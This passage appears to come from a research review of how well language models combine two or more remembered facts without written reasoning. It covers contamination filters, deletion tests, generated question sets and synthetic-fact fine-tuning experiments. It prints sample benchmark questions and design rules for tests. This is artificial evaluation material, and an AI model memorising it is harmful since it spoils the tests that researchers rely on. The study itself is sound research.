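Latent inference would produce this order, but so could luck, depending on when the model learned the facts. Suppose each of the 13 successes was a lucky guess, equally likely to come at any checkpoint. If the model always learned both facts by the halfway point of training, the chance that at least 12 of the 13 guesses came afterwards would be only 0.2%. If it learned them in the first tenth, the chance would be 62%. A repeat of the experiment should report when the model learned the facts and require it to keep giving the right answer over several checkpoints. The 11.8% is not comparable with the scores in the table,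 because it is easier for a model to be right once in 557 chances than for a finished model to be right on its only chance.

The exact search rules out the possibility that a single training sequence stated the composed fact using the listed names. Training on the two facts separately could still have strengthened a direct link between head and answer, as Lin and colleagues described. Such a link would also form only after the model had started learning both facts, so the order of events cannot distinguish it from inference.

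Researchers can now repeat the check on newer models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, announces five models with open training data and 1,707 checkpoints. The smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight high-end GPUs. A laboratory could therefore test the effect of co-occurrence directly by removing every document that names both the head and the answer, retraining the model, and checking whether it still answers correctly. However, a model this small may know too few facts to be useful. The results also may not carry over to standard transformers, because 80% of the layers in these models are recurrent rather than ordinary attention layers.

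### Clean questions that the filter removes

Two names can appear together by chance. Suppose the answer appears in a share p of all documents, the head appears in n documents, and the two have nothing to do with each other. The probability that they share at least one document is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the head appears in 300 documents and the answer in 1% of all documents, the probability that at least one of those 300 also contains the answer by chance is 95%. If the answer appears in only one document in 100,000, the probability is 0.3%. The filter therefore removes most questions with common answers, whether or not any document states the composed fact. The same happens with famous heads, because they appear in many documents.

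This helps explain the unusual mix of questions in SOCRATES. Of the 7,232 questions, 4,484 (62%) ask who won a Nobel Prize or golf's Masters Tournament in the year a certain person was born. The winners' names are much rarer in text than the names of countries. Models are also bad at questions with a year as the bridge, so the filter lowers the overall score both by removing answers that models might have memorized and by leaving a harder mix of questions.

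Reading some of the matching documents helps separate contamination from coincidence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages in the training data matching a model's output word for word. Ruckdeschel and colleagues looked at its matches for an answer about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from helping traumatized people. One matching passage was about the effects of nicotine and caffeine but happened to use the same words about symptoms. In a two-hop test, the researcher could sort a sample of hits into documents that state the composed fact and documents that only contain both names, and report the proportions.

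Another option is to score the discarded questions separately. If accuracy within one relation type rises steeply with the number of shared documents, memorization is a plausible reason. Fame could also explain the rise, because famous names appear in more documents of every kind, so the comparison should be between heads that are about equally common.

### Composed facts that the search misses

An empty search result does not prove that the model never read the composed fact, partly because a page may word it differently. It may call Johansson "the star of *Lost in Translation*", misspell her name, or be in another language. Ruckdeschel and colleagues measured how much exact matching can miss, using 301 queries from a standard test of search engines. Searching for each query's main terms found 70% of the relevant documents on average, and adding synonyms and related terms from Claude Opus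 4.6 raised this to 85%. For the tenth of queries with the worst results, the average rose from 16% to 45%. Those queries were about broad topics, so a good list of aliases may do better for named people and places, but it will still miss some documents. Tools that accept near matches, such as the one in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which searches more than a trillion tokens, may find some of these.

Developers have the same problem when they try to remove test questions from training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo's training data for reworded copies of programming problems from two benchmarks and found that standard cleaning methods removed few of them. The exact rate may differ for facts, but even when a developer says it has removed a test set from the training data, the data may still contain the same content in other words.

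Synthetic text makes the problem worse. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that model-generated text can still lead to the right answer after a developer has deleted the original question. Researchers can search the synthetic part of a public corpus, but when the corpus is closed, they cannot know whether a developer generated thousands of two-hop questions from Wikidata, the database that SOCRATES uses. Yang and colleagues consider this very unlikely for the models they tested, because those models did so badly without written reasoning. That argument is reasonable for the year questions but much weaker for the country questions, where the best models scored over 80%.

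A search also goes out of date. The SOCRATES questions have been online since the study appeared, so newer models may have trained on them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that when benchmark questions appeared in web text, the correct answer was usually there too. Anyone using SOCRATES on a 2026 model should therefore search for the full text of each question as well as for the two names. If the model's training data is closed, writing new questions is safer.

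## Writing questions that are new and hard to guess

When a model's training data is secret, a tester can write questions that join two facts nobody has a reason to join. For example, a tester can ask which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Some web page may mention both Tesla and radon, but hardly anyone would write down this connection between them, so a model that answers correctly has probably not read the answer.

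This relies on a judgement about what people write, which can be wrong, as it was for Press and colleagues' celebrity questions. Most of those questions used the celebrity's birth country as the intermediate step, and pages about a celebrity often mention that country's capital or currency for other reasons. An age and an atomic number have no subject in common and are connected only by the number 86.

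Numbers also make it easy to produce more questions. Pairing 300 famous people with three numbered lists, such as the elements or the winners of a yearly prize, gives up to 900 questions, and a tester can write new ones whenever the old ones leak onto the web.

### Rules for choosing the facts

A question needs many possible answers. Yang and colleagues avoid relations such as a person's blood type, which has so few values that a model will often guess correctly, and comparisons such as which of two people is older, where a guess is right half the time. Allen-Zhu's birth-year questions had only three possible answers. If a model combined the facts on a tenth of such questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 40%, compared with 33% for guessing alone, and the tester would need about 200 questions to tell the two apart. With 50 equally likely answers, the same model would score about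 12%, compared with 2% for guessing alone, and a few dozen questions would be enough.

The bridge should also have many possible values. If it is one of the same two or three countries in most questions of one type, the model can guess the country and then only has to recall the second fact. Yang and colleagues also prefer relations where many heads share each bridge. For example, thousands of well-known people were born in 1984, so nobody is likely to have listed that year's prize winners for each of them.

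A long list of possible answers does little to prevent guessing if one of them is far more popular than the others. Albert Einstein is a natural guess for any question about the Nobel Prize in Physics, so when he is the correct answer, getting it right is weak evidence that the model worked out the year.

The head's name can also contain a clue. The word "Washington" in a university's name may be enough to suggest "The Star-Spangled Banner" when the question asks for the country's anthem. Similarly, the first name "Shohei" suggests a birthplace in Japan, so Yang and colleagues kept only people whose birthplaces are hard to guess from their names, such as Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel. A person's name gives little clue to their age at death, which is another advantage of using numbers.

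Some questions fail because a single relation leads to the same answer, as country of birth does in the Johansson question. Other cases are harder to spot. If a question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain university was founded, and the winner studied there, plenty of text will link the winner to the university without mentioning the year. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases, along with those where the winner came from the same country as the university.

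Finally, the description of the bridge must not work as a name for it. Writers introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" so often that a model can treat the phrase as another name for him. The model can then answer "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" by looking up Johnson's birthday, without first looking up who the 17th president was. In contrast, writers rarely refer to the number 86 as "the age at which Tesla died." The two kinds of phrase have no sharp boundary, but a tester can count how often a phrase appears right next to the name in a public corpus.

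### The deletion test

What counts as an easy guess differs from model to model, so a tester should also check for guessing on each model. Biran and colleagues do this by deleting part of the question. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They make two shortened versions:

- "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the head entity. If the model still answers Yoko Ono, it may simply be naming a well-known spouse.
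- "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation. If the model still answers Yoko Ono, it may have a direct association between the song and Ono.

They dropped a question if the model still gave the answer after either deletion. This removed between 10% (Pythia 12B) and 14% (LLaMA 3 70B) of the 82,020 questions. The test needs only ordinary prompts, so it also works on closed models.

Yang and colleagues' version deletes either the name or the whole description of the bridge, which leaves "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to". They never remove the relation alone, and rely on their corpus search to catch direct associations between head and answer. Three examples with the open model Qwen 2 72B, which answered all three full questions correctly, show why one deletion is not enough:

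| Question | Full question | Name deleted | Whole description deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry in Ryan Cayabyab's birth year (1954) | Linus Pauling | Theodore Richards | Richard Kuhn |
| Nobel Prize in Physics in Turid Balke's birth year (1921) | Albert Einstein | Arthur Ashkin | Albert Einstein |
| Masters Tournament in Mario Cuenca Sandoval's birth year (1975) | Jack Nicklaus | Jack Nicklaus | Tiger Woods |

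Only the first answer counts as a success. Each of the other two remains after only one of the two deletions, so a tester who used a single deletion would miss one of them.

A deletion test cannot prove whether a model recalled an answer or inferred it. A model might interpret "The spouse of Imagine is" as a clumsy question about the singer and still go through John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono. A model that memorized the composed fact could lose the answer when the name is missing, just as a model that infers it would. The model may also fail simply because the shortened sentence is odd.

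Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran deletion tests on five existing sets of multi-hop questions in which the prompt supplies the facts. They took questions that three recent models had answered correctly, removed one needed fact at a time, and counted how often the answer became wrong. It did so in only 17–27% of cases on three standard sets, and in 44–49% on two sets designed to defeat shortcuts. To check whether deleting text was itself causing the errors, they also removed a similar amount of irrelevant text. This barely changed accuracy on the standard sets, so the losses came from the missing fact.

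Some of the answers that stayed correct after a fact was deleted may have involved inference, because a model that already knows the deleted fact can combine it with the facts still in the prompt. Tao and colleagues rewrote 790 of the questions with invented names and, for each step, added a complete false chain that led to a different answer. Deleting a needed fact then made 94% of correct answers wrong, up from 27% before the rewrite. When the models had all the facts but still answered the rewritten questions incorrectly, about two thirds of their answers were the endpoints of the false chains.

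The tester can replace the head of a short question about remembered facts with another of the same kind, such as a different song by a different singer, since the question has no irrelevant text to remove. The sentence stays natural, and a model that infers the answer should name the new singer's spouse. If it still answers Yoko Ono, its answer probably doesn't depend on the song.

The tester must also decide which questions to drop. The SOCRATES rule drops only the guessable questions that the model answered correctly, which can lower the score. Suppose a model combines the facts on 50 of 100 questions. For 20 of the 100, the correct answer is also the model's default, the one it gives to a shortened prompt, and the model gets 10 of those 20 right by inference. Dropping only those 10 leaves 40 correct out of 90, or 44%. Dropping all 20 leaves 40 correct out of 80, which is the true rate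 of 50%.

The size of this bias depends on what the model does when inference fails. If it always gives its default answer then, it gets all 20 of those questions right, the procedure drops all 20, and the score is again 50%. To avoid the problem in both cases, a filter can drop every question the model answers correctly after a deletion, whether or not it got the full version right. Biran and colleagues' filter works this way.

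### Greenblatt's generated questions

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote a script that generates questions joined mostly by numbers. Each question starts with something that gives a whole number. It may be an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, the number of seats a state has in a legislature, or a piece of trivia such as the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. The number then picks out one of three things:

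- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that was that many places along in joining the union
- the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number, such as a Nobel Prize, an acting Oscar or Miss America

A third step can go from the state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from the award winner to their birth year or the day of the month they were born. One three-hop question is "What is the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death?" If the third step also gives a number, the script can add a fourth step.

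Greenblatt built several of the rules above into the script. For each template, the most common answer is correct for less than 5% of the questions, and the same limit applies to the intermediate values. The script uses only Nobel Prizes with a single winner. It never uses the same kind of step twice in one question, which prevents questions such as "Which element has the atomic number of oxygen?" Greenblatt also kept the finished questions out of the public code, so that future models would be less likely to train on them. Anyone with the script can generate a new set.

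In two checks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Missing knowledge and confusing wording can therefore explain few of its failures when it answers without written reasoning. The checks do not show that older models knew the facts equally well, so some of their failures may come from missing knowledge, and the scores do not measure latent composability.

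In the main test, the model had to give the answer immediately, and writing anything before it counted as an error. GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Two newer models did better, especially with filler tokens, which in this case meant counting from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
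|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a sharper drop than the results on shorter chains would suggest. Each hop after the first requires a join between facts. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at each join 60% of the time, it would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. It would also get 22% of four-hop questions right, far more than it did. The longer questions use a different mix of facts, which may explain some of the difference. The model may also run out of layers, as in the failures that Biran and colleagues studied.

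The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The service may still have sometimes hidden the reasoning, and Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the score at slightly under 10%.

The choice of facts also made a large difference. On a smaller set limited to better-known facts about elements and states, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests this is because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the smaller set left out. Two models can look far apart or nearly equal depending on which templates a tester includes, so published scores should be accompanied by a list of the templates used.

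Greenblatt also tried two questions that the AI researcher Leo Gao had posed in January 2023 as a test of future models. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right all 128 times. The harder one adds the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and asks for the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

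Gemini scored only 36% with filler tokens on a generated set of questions like the harder one. Greenblatt thinks Gao's question is easier than most because the second number is so small and familiar. The two questions had also been public for three years, so a model could have trained on discussions of them. Either way, the 80% from one question was a poor estimate of how well Gemini handles such questions.

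Greenblatt tested whether the difficulty lay in memory by putting tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This suggests that the difficulty was in recalling one fact after another.

### GPT-6 Astra on longer chains

In September 2026 Rohan Subramani wrote 24 new questions and asked them to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 22 of the questions 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 answers per model. He instructed the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's service reported no hidden reasoning for any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

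The most informative part is a set of four questions that form a ladder. The simplest names Belgrade and asks the model to find the inventor whose name the city's international airport bears, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each harder version replaces a name with a description, so the model has to work out one more thing first:

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
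|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four questions have the same answer and the same final steps. If Astra had guessed the element, or had recognized the airport from the words "inventor" and "international airport", the starting point would have made little difference. The fall from 100% to 20% suggests that Astra's answer usually depended on the earlier part of the question, though longer and more awkward wording could account for some of the fall. With 50 answers per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 20%.

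Subramani estimates that Astra can handle chains of roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani thinks a likely explanation is that Astra is a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in an early layer becomes available again after the model has worked out the bridge. This test can't distinguish that explanation from others, such as better training or a larger model.

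Astra also follows chains better when the prompt contains the facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 sets of tasks without written reasoning. One is a lookup task of this kind, with chains of up to ten steps. Astra got all 1,000 questions right, while GPT-5.5 got 63%.

Subramani's questions are better evidence that Astra improved on Sol than of how many steps Astra takes. Subramani picked them by hand, and the 540 answers per model cover only 24 questions. Asking one question 50 times gives a good estimate for that question but little information about other questions. The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers, but it could still have guessed or skipped steps.

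Some of the questions also break the design rules. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only about seven likely elements in the airport question. A guess would be right perhaps one time in seven, so Astra's 20% on the hardest version and Sol's 30% on the easiest may reflect little or no inference. Another question asks for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra got it right every time, both in this version and in one that described Japan by its flag and asked for the grain in its national drink. The second version may not require the extra steps it adds, because a red disc on a white field is almost another name for Japan, and a model might guess the grain or the physicist without identifying the country.

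Subramani didn't run a deletion test. The obvious one for the airport question would remove the city and ask only about an inventor with an international airport named after them. Few such airports exist, so Astra might still give the right element. If it did, its 100% on the Belgrade version wouldn't show that it had looked up the city's airport. A second test would replace Belgrade with another city whose airport is named after an inventor with a surname of a different length.

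## Teaching invented facts and withholding their combinations

A tester who writes new questions about real facts has to guess what people have written on the web, and invented facts remove that guesswork. Suppose a tester makes up three names and trains a model on two sentences, "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Nobody has written online where Russ's spouse was born, because Russ doesn't exist. If the model answers "Showing" when asked, it could have been trained on the combined fact only if the tester's own text included it.

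The two facts must be in separate training documents, because a model that reads "Russ" and then "Showing" a sentence later can learn to predict the city directly from the name. The tester also has to make sure that packing documents into training sequences doesn't put both facts in the same sequence.

Testers often add worked two-hop questions to the training text to show the model what kind of answer they want. Each one states a composed fact, so the same question can't also be in the test. This also applies to example questions in the test prompt.

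Entities can overlap in less obvious ways. Suppose Hay is also the sister of someone called Virgin, and a worked example gives Showing as the birthplace of Virgin's sister. The question about Russ is still new, but the model has now practised going from Hay to Showing in the middle of a chain. In several of the experiments below, whether the model succeeded depended on this kind of practice. A tester may allow the overlap but should report it.

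### Two invented facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues created 693 triplets of names, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They divided the triplets into two sets:

- For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data asked who the person's spouse was and where the spouse was born. It also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning.
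- For the other 243, the training data had only the two single-fact questions. The researchers held back the two-hop questions for the test.

They worded every question-answer pair in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts rather than particular sentences. This gave 54,000 pairs (450 × 4 × 30) for the demonstrated triplets and 14,580 (243 × 2 × 30) for the held-out ones, or 68,580 in total.

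The researchers fine-tuned four models from 2024 on this data: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and answered the held-out two-hop questions well when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though the prompt contained 20 worked examples from the training data and the open models could only choose among cities that were correct answers to test questions.

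Accuracy can miss a small amount of learning, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss of the two open models. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an answer. Suppose there are 243 possible cities and training raises the probability of the correct one from 0.4% to 2%. The model will still usually name another city, so its accuracy will hardly change, but its loss on the correct answer will fall from 5.5 to 3.9. The researchers compared the loss on correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions. The two stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not begun to favour the correct city.

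Llama 3 8B's accuracy on direct answers stayed at chance when the researchers removed the training examples with written reasoning, and also when they removed all two-hop examples.

They then tried to repair the failure in two ways. One further tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong layer order, although that alone would have made the model fail on only about half of the questions. They trained the spouse facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birth-city facts into higher ones. The loss fell slightly, but accuracy stayed at chance.

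They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the demonstrated triplets but not for the held-out ones. Because it never reliably represented the spouse on the test questions, the experiment didn't show whether doing so would have been enough to answer them.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the bridge has two roles. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal form that works for output may not work as the input to another lookup. Written reasoning avoids this because "Hay" becomes part of the input.

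### Both facts in one document

The researchers repeated the experiment with each couple's two facts in the same training document, spouse fact first. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the held-out two-hop questions directly.

This is weak evidence of latent inference. When the model is trained to predict "Showing", the name "Russ" appears earlier in the same text, so training can link the two directly. The model may then be able to answer the question without using Hay, even though the training text never states the composed fact. Balesni and colleagues themselves offer this as a possible explanation.

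They also tried separating the facts with other text. Adding details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still better than chance.

Even the result with three other couples doesn't establish inference. A model that had loosely linked Russ with all four cities in the document would pick the right one a quarter of the time, far more often than it would by guessing among all the cities in the test. A fairer baseline is how often the model names each of the other three cities. If it names Showing much more often than any of them, a loose link between Russ and the whole document can't explain the result, although a specific link between Russ and Showing still could.

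Web pages also tend to put related facts together. A biography that names a singer's husband may well mention his home town in the next paragraph. Such links may explain some of models' success with real two-hop questions. Yang and colleagues' co-occurrence search would catch these links, which a search for sentences stating the composed fact would miss.

### One invented fact and one real one

The semi-synthetic test, which joins an invented fact to a real one, comes from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). The researchers taught OLMo 7B facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They also made the invented fact the second step, teaching the model that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and asking who was mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji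 temple.

They scored the model by ranking the possible answers from most to least probable and recording how many wrong answers came above the right one. A perfect score is 0, and guessing among 20 options would give an average of 9.5. They then repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen, so that it had to store the new facts in the others:

| Layers that could change | Recalling the new fact | New fact as the first hop | New fact as the second hop |
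|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | About 9 | 9.25 | 9.50 |
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly wherever they were stored, but it could use them for the first hop only when they were in the lower layers, and for the second hop mainly when they were in the upper layers. This pattern would be expected if the model looks up the bridge entity first, then uses it for a second lookup in higher layers. Ordinary training stored the facts in both the lower and upper layers.

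Feng and colleagues found that models often combined the taught facts only at certain learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. A tester who tries only one learning rate and finds that the model doesn't combine the facts may have picked an unsuitable rate.

The order of the training data mattered too. The researchers gave each city a random animal and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". A model that learned the "dax" facts before the implications, or both together, could later infer the animal for new people. A model that learned all the implications first did much worse, even though it had learned every training sentence. Feng and colleagues think a model learns how to use stored facts by training on consequences of facts it already knows. Worked examples should therefore come after the single facts or alongside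 them. Balesni and colleagues mixed the two in their main experiment, so the order is unlikely to explain that failure.

Balesni and colleagues extended the semi-synthetic test to 17 datasets, each with about 20 invented facts. In one, Llama 3 8B learned the favourite programming languages of fictional people, such as Scala for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. The researchers then asked the model about real attributes of the person's favourite language, such as its creator (Martin Odersky for Scala). The training data contained no two-hop examples.

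The model answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. By the estimate given earlier, that is about 31% of the questions for which it knew both facts. This was well above chance, and the loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on shuffled answers. Learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain why this test succeeded and the fully invented one failed.

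This is much stronger evidence than the same-document result. No document mentions both Nadia and Odersky, so neither name was ever in the context when the model learned to predict the other. Balesni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts cannot explain the result. That conclusion is slightly too strong, for two reasons.

Invented names can contain clues. Another of the datasets covers countries of birth and includes the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland. Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname, so a model could guess Finland without having learned anything about Nadia. To catch this, a tester can ask the model every two-hop question before fine-tuning and drop the ones it gets right. The tester can also train a second copy of the model with the pairs reassigned, so that Nadia now prefers Python. If the copy's answers change to match, the clues in the names aren't responsible.

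The other concern is the side effect that Lin and colleagues described, in which training the model to go from Nadia to Scala could also strengthen a direct link from Nadia to things the model already associates with Scala, including Odersky. Reassigning the pairs would not expose this, because the direct links would change too. A better check is to remove the linking relation and ask about "the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen", or to replace it and ask who created her favourite board game. If "Odersky" is more probable after either question than it was before fine-tuning, a direct link is probably contributing.

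Real facts also differ in how well they support new conclusions. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a known fact "active" if the model can use it to infer other things, and "inert" if the model can only recall it. Facts were more likely to be active if a simple linear formula could recover them from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. Whether a fact could be recovered this way predicted generalization better than whether the model could recall it. The paper studied statistical inferences rather than two-hop questions, but the results of a semi-synthetic test may similarly depend on which real facts the tester chooses.

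### Facts that the model has practised combining

When researchers train a small model from scratch, they control which composed facts it sees and also which single facts ever take part in one. Here, a *practised* fact means one that at least one two-hop training example uses. The model learns the other facts too, but only on their own. Every test question asks for a new combination, and there are four kinds:

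| First fact in the chain | Second fact in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Can succeed after still longer training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Fails |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Fails |

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* covers the first and last rows. The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer model on all 40,000 facts, making 95% of them available for two-hop examples. With 7.2 examples per available fact, the model learned its training data almost perfectly in about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts was at most 9.2%. The researchers kept training for around 50 times as long, and that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This kind of late improvement is called grokking. For pairs of unpractised facts, accuracy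 was still zero after two million steps.

The proposed explanation is that the model first memorizes every training combination separately, which requires storing 8.2 facts for each single fact (the fact itself plus 7.2 combinations). Training then slowly moves the model towards a more compact arrangement, which keeps the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy in the upper layers for use as second hops. This requires at most two stored facts for each single fact. A higher ratio of examples to facts makes memorization take more storage, and with 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning its training data.

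This would also explain the zero result. If a fact is never the second hop of a training example, training doesn't push the model to store a copy of it in the upper layers. The researchers improved the result by making layers share parameters, so that a fact stored once was available at more than one depth.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, reported results for the middle two rows using a similar model. The model could eventually use an unpractised fact as the first hop, but never as the second. It succeeded with first hops when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

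They also found that the model had to practise using a fact in the same position where a test question would need it. When they removed some facts from the second position in every training example but still used them as first hops, the model failed on test questions that needed those facts as second hops. It did as well as before on the other questions. Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on position in the experiment described near the start.

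Ye and colleagues consider the success with unpractised first hops partly illusory. Their models read a question as a sequence of symbols, with the head first, then the first relation, then the second. After the first relation, the hidden state is identical for a single-fact question and a two-hop question, because the model hasn't yet read anything that distinguishes them. Training on single facts therefore shapes the state that two-hop questions use. Practised facts teach the model how to represent the bridge in that state, and the model gradually comes to represent the bridge for unpractised facts in the same way. When the researchers removed the practised single facts from training, leaving only the two-hop examples and the unpractised facts, the success with unpractised first hops disappeared.

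"Illusory" seems too strong a word if the question is whether the model recalled its answer, because no training example contained the combination. But the result depends on the format. "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" begin differently, so learning one gives a model less automatic help with the other.

The four cases help explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their 243 held-out triplets belong in the last row, because no training example used either fact in a combination. Small models also fail in this case, however long they train. The semi-synthetic questions probably belong in the second row. Nadia's favourite language is an unpractised fact, but the model may well have learned from web text to use the fact about Scala's creator at the end of a chain. Llama 3's training data is not public, so outsiders cannot check this.

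Feng and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. When they taught OLMo 7B a new mayor for Tokyo, they put an unpractised fact at the end of the chain. The small models never succeeded with that arrangement, but OLMo still ranked the right mayor near the top. Ranking is an easier test than naming the answer, and a direct link between the temple and the new mayor could help. A large pretrained model may also be more flexible than one that has seen only a few thousand symbols.

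### A test with 100,000 invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes a much larger test in ordinary English. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They split these people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy, and trained small models from scratch on biographies of all 100,000.

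For one group, which can be called the exposed group, they also added text that combined facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." Then they fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed group. They tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group, whose members had never appeared in a combination. The results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters were:

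| Combined text about the exposed group | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people in the test | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the name | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

The 76% may not show latent inference on new questions, because the questions were new only to the fine-tuning stage. The paper describes adding combined text about the exposed group as a whole, and reports no step that withheld the combinations used in the test. A model could therefore have been trained on the statement that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford before the researchers asked it where that friend was born.

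Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. When the researchers counted only questions for which the model got both single facts right, accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. It also fell for the five other kinds of combined text that had produced high scores. A model that infers its answers should do better when it knows both facts, so at least part of the 76% is probably recall. The paper's figures for single facts are not fully consistent with each other, however, and some of them may come from different runs.

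The 1% for unexposed people is easier to interpret. In the most successful setting, the model answered 82% of single-fact questions about them correctly, so missing knowledge explains only a small part of the failure. Training on combined text about 50,000 other people had not taught it a rule it could apply to new people. A Llama-style model of the same size gave the same result. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% even for exposed people.

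A modified experiment could separate recall from inference. For each exposed person, the researchers could include some combinations, such as the friend's employer, and test only those they left out, such as the friend's birth city. If accuracy stayed high, recall of a stated combination could not be the reason.

In another variant, the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights instead of using a lighter method that changes only a small part of them. Single-fact accuracy for unexposed people dropped to 1%, compared with 93% for the lighter method. Testers should therefore repeat the fact check after the last stage of training, since later training can reduce a model's accuracy on facts it learned earlier.

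### Storing each fact twice

If a model needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, latent two-hop answering should take up more of its memory. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose of EleutherAI tested this prediction in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025).

Their starting point was an earlier finding that a thoroughly trained transformer can store about two bits of factual information per parameter. If there are N people, naming one of them takes log₂ N bits. With R relations per person, such as "mother" or "boss", there are N × R single facts and N × R² two-hop questions. A model could answer the questions in three ways, which need very different amounts of storage:

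| What the model stores | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single fact once | N × R × log₂ N | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Each single fact twice | 2 × N × R × log₂ N | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | N × R² × log₂ N | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

(The example leaves out the storage needed for people's names and other details.)

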